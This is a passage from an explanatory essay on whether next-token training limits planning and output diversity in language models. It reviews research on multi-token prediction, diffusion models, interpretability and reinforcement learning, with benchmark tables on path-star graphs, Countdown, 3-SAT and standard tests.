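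Several other groups have found that random input increases variety, though none used seed-conditioning itself. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) asked models to write a random string and then use it to choose an answer. On a benchmark of open-ended questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6.2 distinct answers in eight attempts, compared with 4.7 when the prompt only asked for diversity and 5.6 at a higher temperature. The method needs no special training, and it is clear how it works. When choosing among fixed options, for example, the model often added up the string's character codes and used the remainder after division to pick one.

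*Moir* (2026) describes an even simpler intervention, which places a single random token before the text. In one chat model, this cut the share of outputs that began with the most common first token from over 52% to 0.66%, though a varied opening doesn't guarantee a good or original text. *Noise Your Prompt* (2026) reports that small diffusion-style models produced a wider range of puzzle solutions after training with noise in the prompt. The method also improved results on some summarising tasks but made no difference in open-ended dialogue. Raghunathan reports a fourfold gain in efficiency on mathematical reasoning from mode-conditioning, a related method that uses a prefix to push the model towards different lines of reasoning.

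For everyday language, it remains unclear how much of the problem comes from the training objective. In *CREATE*, Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) built a natural-language task similar to the discovery tasks, in which a model must find many different chains of association between two concepts. Models that reason at length before answering did not always do better, even when they could write a great deal. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compares text from OLMo, an open language model, with its training text. About 71% of the two-word sequences in the training text were distinct, compared with 56% in the model's output when it sampled each token with exactly the probability it had learned. A perfect next-token predictor would show no such gap, so OLMo has lost some of the variety in its training data. Testing whether a multi-token objective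 would have preserved more of it would require a second model trained on the same text with that objective.

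## Do other training methods do better?

Since 2024, several groups have trained similar models on the same text with different objectives, but they have mostly compared the models' abilities and seldom the variety of their output. The best-known early comparison is *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024). Its form of multi-token prediction hides less of the answer from the model than teacherless training does.

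### Parallel output heads

A language model ends in an output head, which turns its internal state into a prediction of the next token. Gloeckle and colleagues added heads that predict later tokens from the same state. The second head predicts the token after next, the third predicts the one after that, and so on.

On the path 10, 22, 6, 13 from the path-star example, a two-headed model that has read the graph and the 10 must predict both 22 and 6. The cheat doesn't work for the 6, because the model hasn't read the 22 yet. One position later it has read the correct 22, and the first head can use the cheat again to predict the 6. Teacherless training, by contrast, hides the whole answer throughout. After training a multi-headed model, a developer can discard the extra heads and generate text as usual, or use them to draft several tokens at once, which made generation up to three times as fast.

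Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes on computer code, with the same total number of parameters in the multi-token and next-token models at each size. The smallest models did worse with extra heads. In his slides, Nagarajan compares this result with the failure of teacherless training on small models. At 13 billion parameters, the multi-token model solved 12% more problems than the next-token model on one programming benchmark and 17% more on another.

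Results on ordinary language were mixed. Seven-billion-parameter models wrote better summaries after multi-token training, but predicting four tokens slightly lowered their scores on multiple-choice tests. On school mathematics, the two-token model was ahead of the next-token model after 200 billion training tokens but behind it after 500 billion. Nagarajan's claim about wasted data could explain an advantage that shrinks as data grows, but it doesn't explain a reversal.

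Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that the method works by giving more weight to important choices. A hard choice affects the prediction of its own token and of later tokens predicted from before the choice. By their count, a model that predicts n tokens at a time gives such a choice a weight of n(n + 1)/2, compared with n for an inconsequential token. With four tokens, the weights are 10 and 4.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a variant in its DeepSeek-V3 model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the extra targets may improve data efficiency and help the model to "pre-plan". But the extra modules work in sequence, and the one that predicts the token after next also receives the correct next token. On the path-star puzzle, that module would receive 22 before predicting 6, so the cheat would still work. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) says DeepSeek's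 test of the method ignored the extra training time. According to *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), the MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next models have adopted the design. Their developers may have adopted it because the modules can also speed up generation, so its popularity is poor evidence that it improves planning.

### A puzzle without the cheat

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests parallel heads on path-star graphs with two paths of five nodes. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% regardless of the number of examples. A small model trained to predict two tokens reached 100% with 500,000 examples, even though it generated its answers one token at a time from the first head.

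They then built a puzzle where the cheat isn't possible. In their binary trees, every node on the way to the goal has two onward edges, so knowing the correct answer so far doesn't reveal the next node. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small model, so blocking the cheat can't be the only reason it helps.

The trees also give some support to the original diagnosis, because next-token training began to work on them and improved with more data. Frydenlund's account also fits this result. Near the end of a path through a tree, the model still has to search, but only a short way, so predicting the later nodes gives it the easy practice that the path-star puzzle lacks.

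Huang and colleagues explain the remaining advantage with a proof about a simplified two-layer transformer. In their example, the model reads the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, then the goal 0 and the start 3, and has to answer 6.

1. The second head has to predict 0, which always stands one place before the end of the input. This easy task teaches the first layer to look one place back.
2. In the edge list, the number one place back from 0 is 6. Once the first layer has learned its habit, the second layer only has to find the 0 in the list to obtain the 6.

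Under next-token training alone, the second layer starts by averaging over every position. The answer is never one place before the end, so the training signal pushes the first layer away from the behaviour the task requires. The second head avoids this because it trains the first layer directly, which Huang and colleagues call gradient decoupling. Their proof depends on a convenient layout, with the goal immediately before the start, but they found similar behaviour in an eight-layer transformer on larger graphs.

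They also tested two harder tasks. In Countdown, the goal is to combine given numbers to reach a target, as in (97 − 40) ÷ (14 − 11) = 19. In 3-SAT, the goal is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions all at once.

| Tokens predicted at a time | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (next-token) | 60.3% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 63.1% |
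| 5 | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| 6 | 63.2% | 82.0% |
| 7 | 64.9% | 87.5% |

The gain is very large on 3-SAT but small on Countdown, although Huang and colleagues say both tasks require the model to work out the full solution before it writes anything. Knowing that a task requires planning ahead is therefore not enough to predict how much the objective will help.

### Predicting a summary of the future

In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had less success with parallel heads. They used graphs with two paths of length six or eight. A small transformer with one extra head learned the training examples perfectly but failed on new graphs, and even four extra heads did not solve the task with paths of length eight. Path length is the most likely reason these results differ from those of Huang and colleagues. On a long path, the second node is almost as far from the goal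 as the first, so it is almost as hard to predict.

Their alternative, future summary prediction, keeps the ordinary head and adds one that predicts a summary of the coming text. In the simplest version, the summary is an unordered list of later tokens. At node 10 in the earlier example, the model would have to list 6 and 13. It can copy 13 from the request, and finding 6 takes one backward step, so the listed tokens require searches of different lengths. This version solved both graphs perfectly.

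A list is less useful when most of the later text has nothing to do with the current passage. Mahajan and colleagues showed this by stringing unrelated families together in the sibling discovery task. With more than six families, predicting the list no longer sped up learning. They then trained a second model to read text backwards and used its internal state as the summary, which sped up learning at every number of families they tried. Models trained with every method, including next-token training, eventually wrote coherent families. The test therefore supports Nagarajan's claim about efficiency but didn't measure originality.

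The same researchers, who thank Nagarajan for comments on a draft, also trained models with eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text and code. The table's mathematics and programming columns show the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Training objective | Science questions (ARC-Easy) | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) | Programming (MBPP) |
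|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 71.8% | 71.6% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| One extra head | 73.6% | 67.8% | 30.9% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek's design | 61.7% | 70.4% | 33.5% | 67.8% |
| Learned summary | 76.6% | 70.5% | 35.1% | 68.3% |

The learned summary did best on three of these benchmarks, though its lead on harder maths is within the margin of error. At three billion parameters, DeepSeek's design beat the learned summary on most tasks. The comparison also gave the methods the same data but not the same computing power, since training the backward model roughly doubles the computing power needed. Mahajan and colleagues defend this by arguing that text is now scarcer than computing power. Their results suggest that next-token training fails to use some of the useful information in the data, but not that a developer would save money by switching.

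### Diffusion models at larger scale

Diffusion models need 16 times as much training computation as next-token models to predict text equally well, according to a widely quoted estimate. Wang, He and colleagues trained about 1,700 models to check this estimate in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). Their baseline figure was 17.8 times. It fell to 12.8 when they scored the same diffusion models in the order in which such models actually fill in tokens.

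They reduced the multiple further with block diffusion, which writes a text block by block from left to right and uses diffusion only within each block. With a more efficient architecture, the multiple was 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens, 4.6 for blocks of eight and 3.0 for blocks of four. With blocks of a single token, the method would amount to next-token prediction. The multiple therefore falls as diffusion gives up the long lookahead that makes it interesting to Nagarajan.

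The comparison can favour diffusion when text is scarce. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of model on repeated passes over limited data. The next-token models led at first but soon stopped improving, and with enough computation the diffusion models overtook them on both prediction and practical language tasks. This fits Nagarajan's claim that next-token training wastes data, although using the data better again takes more computation.

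These two comparisons concern prediction and general benchmarks. *Beyond Autoregression* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested planning more directly, and reported 91.5% accuracy on Countdown for a diffusion model, compared with 45.8% for next-token models. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026), one type of diffusion model beat a next-token model of the same size on school maths after fine-tuning, despite predicting text less well. School maths is a weaker test of planning because a model can write out the steps as it goes.

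The evidence on diversity is thin. Sahoo and colleagues used a statistical measure of token variety and found broadly similar diversity in next-token and diffusion models. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one small model of each kind on children's stories and generated 1,000 samples from each. Only 3.3% of the next-token samples had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93.4% of the diffusion samples. The two models were nearly equal on most other measures.

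Almost every next-token sample began with "Once", while some diffusion samples started in the middle of a scene. This difference is less impressive than it looks. A model that has learned how children's stories begin would be expected to start with "Once", and the diffusion model had 32% more parameters and used different sampling settings, including a penalty for repetition. Vicentino ran the experiment once and did not check for copying, so it doesn't show whether either model's stories were original.

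### The case for keeping next-token training

Defenders can accept much of this and still argue that developers should fix the data or add later stages of training rather than change the pre-training objective. They can draw on Malach's 2023 argument about chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Suppose the training text for the path-star example read "13, 6, 22, 10, so the path is 10, 22, 6, 13". The model would need one lookup for each token of the working, and could then reverse the working to get the answer. The experiment with reversed answers suggests that next-token training could teach this easily.

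Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, offers a different defence. To choose between "a" and "an", a writer has to know the next word. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that when a model makes this choice, its internal state already contains a prediction of the word that follows. Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Knows the Future*, found that ordinary next-token models hold a lot of information about tokens beyond the next one. Researchers at Anthropic have found their model Claude preparing a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it, and they could change the line by altering the planned word.

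The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* cites another Anthropic finding as evidence that a simple objective can produce complex mechanisms. To predict where a line of text will break, Claude represents the number of characters as a position on a spiral in six dimensions and compares positions by rotating the spiral. But this research shows only that planning can emerge, not how much data it took or whether another objective would have needed less. Claude's training also included more than next-token prediction.

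Recent mathematics is the most striking evidence of what complete systems can do. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post of December 2026, djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. The post counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than it counts for 1992 to 2025 combined. These results count against the claim that AI systems can't plan or produce original work. But they don't settle the dispute about objectives, because they come from whole systems that may combine pre-training with reinforcement learning, long chains of reasoning and proof checkers. Nobody has run the same systems with a different pre-training objective.

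Only Frydenlund, among these defenders, answers Nagarajan directly. Malach wrote before the 2024 paper appeared, and the essay, the interpretability research and djbinder's post are about broader questions.

### Can reinforcement learning fill the gap?

In his *FAQ*, Nagarajan agrees ("Totally!") that chain of thought or reinforcement learning could fix the failure. Besides his point about waste, he asks whether some tasks require a "spark" that no written chain of steps can provide. He also doubts that reinforcement learning can teach skills the model doesn't already have, particularly where rewards are rare. According to the slides, if reinforcement learning only brings out hidden skills, developers should want pre-training to instil as many skills as possible from the available data.

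Research on that condition is divided. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models solved more problems when both were given many attempts. This suggests that training made the models favor solutions they could already find and narrowed the range of approaches they tried. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained for longer and on more varied tasks. Their model solved some problems that the original could not solve regardless of how many attempts it was given. Nagarajan's condition therefore seems to hold for some training runs but not for reinforcement learning in general.

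The path-star puzzle shows why the starting model matters. If the model writes only the answer, it guesses the right path half the time on a two-path graph, so it is rewarded often. But the reward indicates only whether the first node was right, and the 2024 experiments found that training on the first node alone didn't work. Reinforcement learning would probably help only if the model wrote out some reasoning first and occasionally traced the path backwards by chance, because training could then reinforce that habit.

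Rare rewards are a separate obstacle. In the earlier example of ten blind choices with five options each, a random attempt succeeds about once in ten million tries, so a thousand attempts would have roughly a one in 10,000 chance of earning any reward. Developers can make rewards more frequent by using easier problems or giving credit for partial progress, but both depend on someone knowing what progress looks like.

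Nagarajan also asks in the slides how anyone would use reinforcement learning to improve originality. On his four creativity tasks, the score could be the reward, because a program can compute it. For real text, he says, people disagree about what counts as novel, and comparing each output with the whole internet is hard at scale. Open mathematical problems largely avoid these difficulties, since the first correct proof is new by definition and a proof checker can verify it, but there is no equivalent check for jokes, stories or research ideas.
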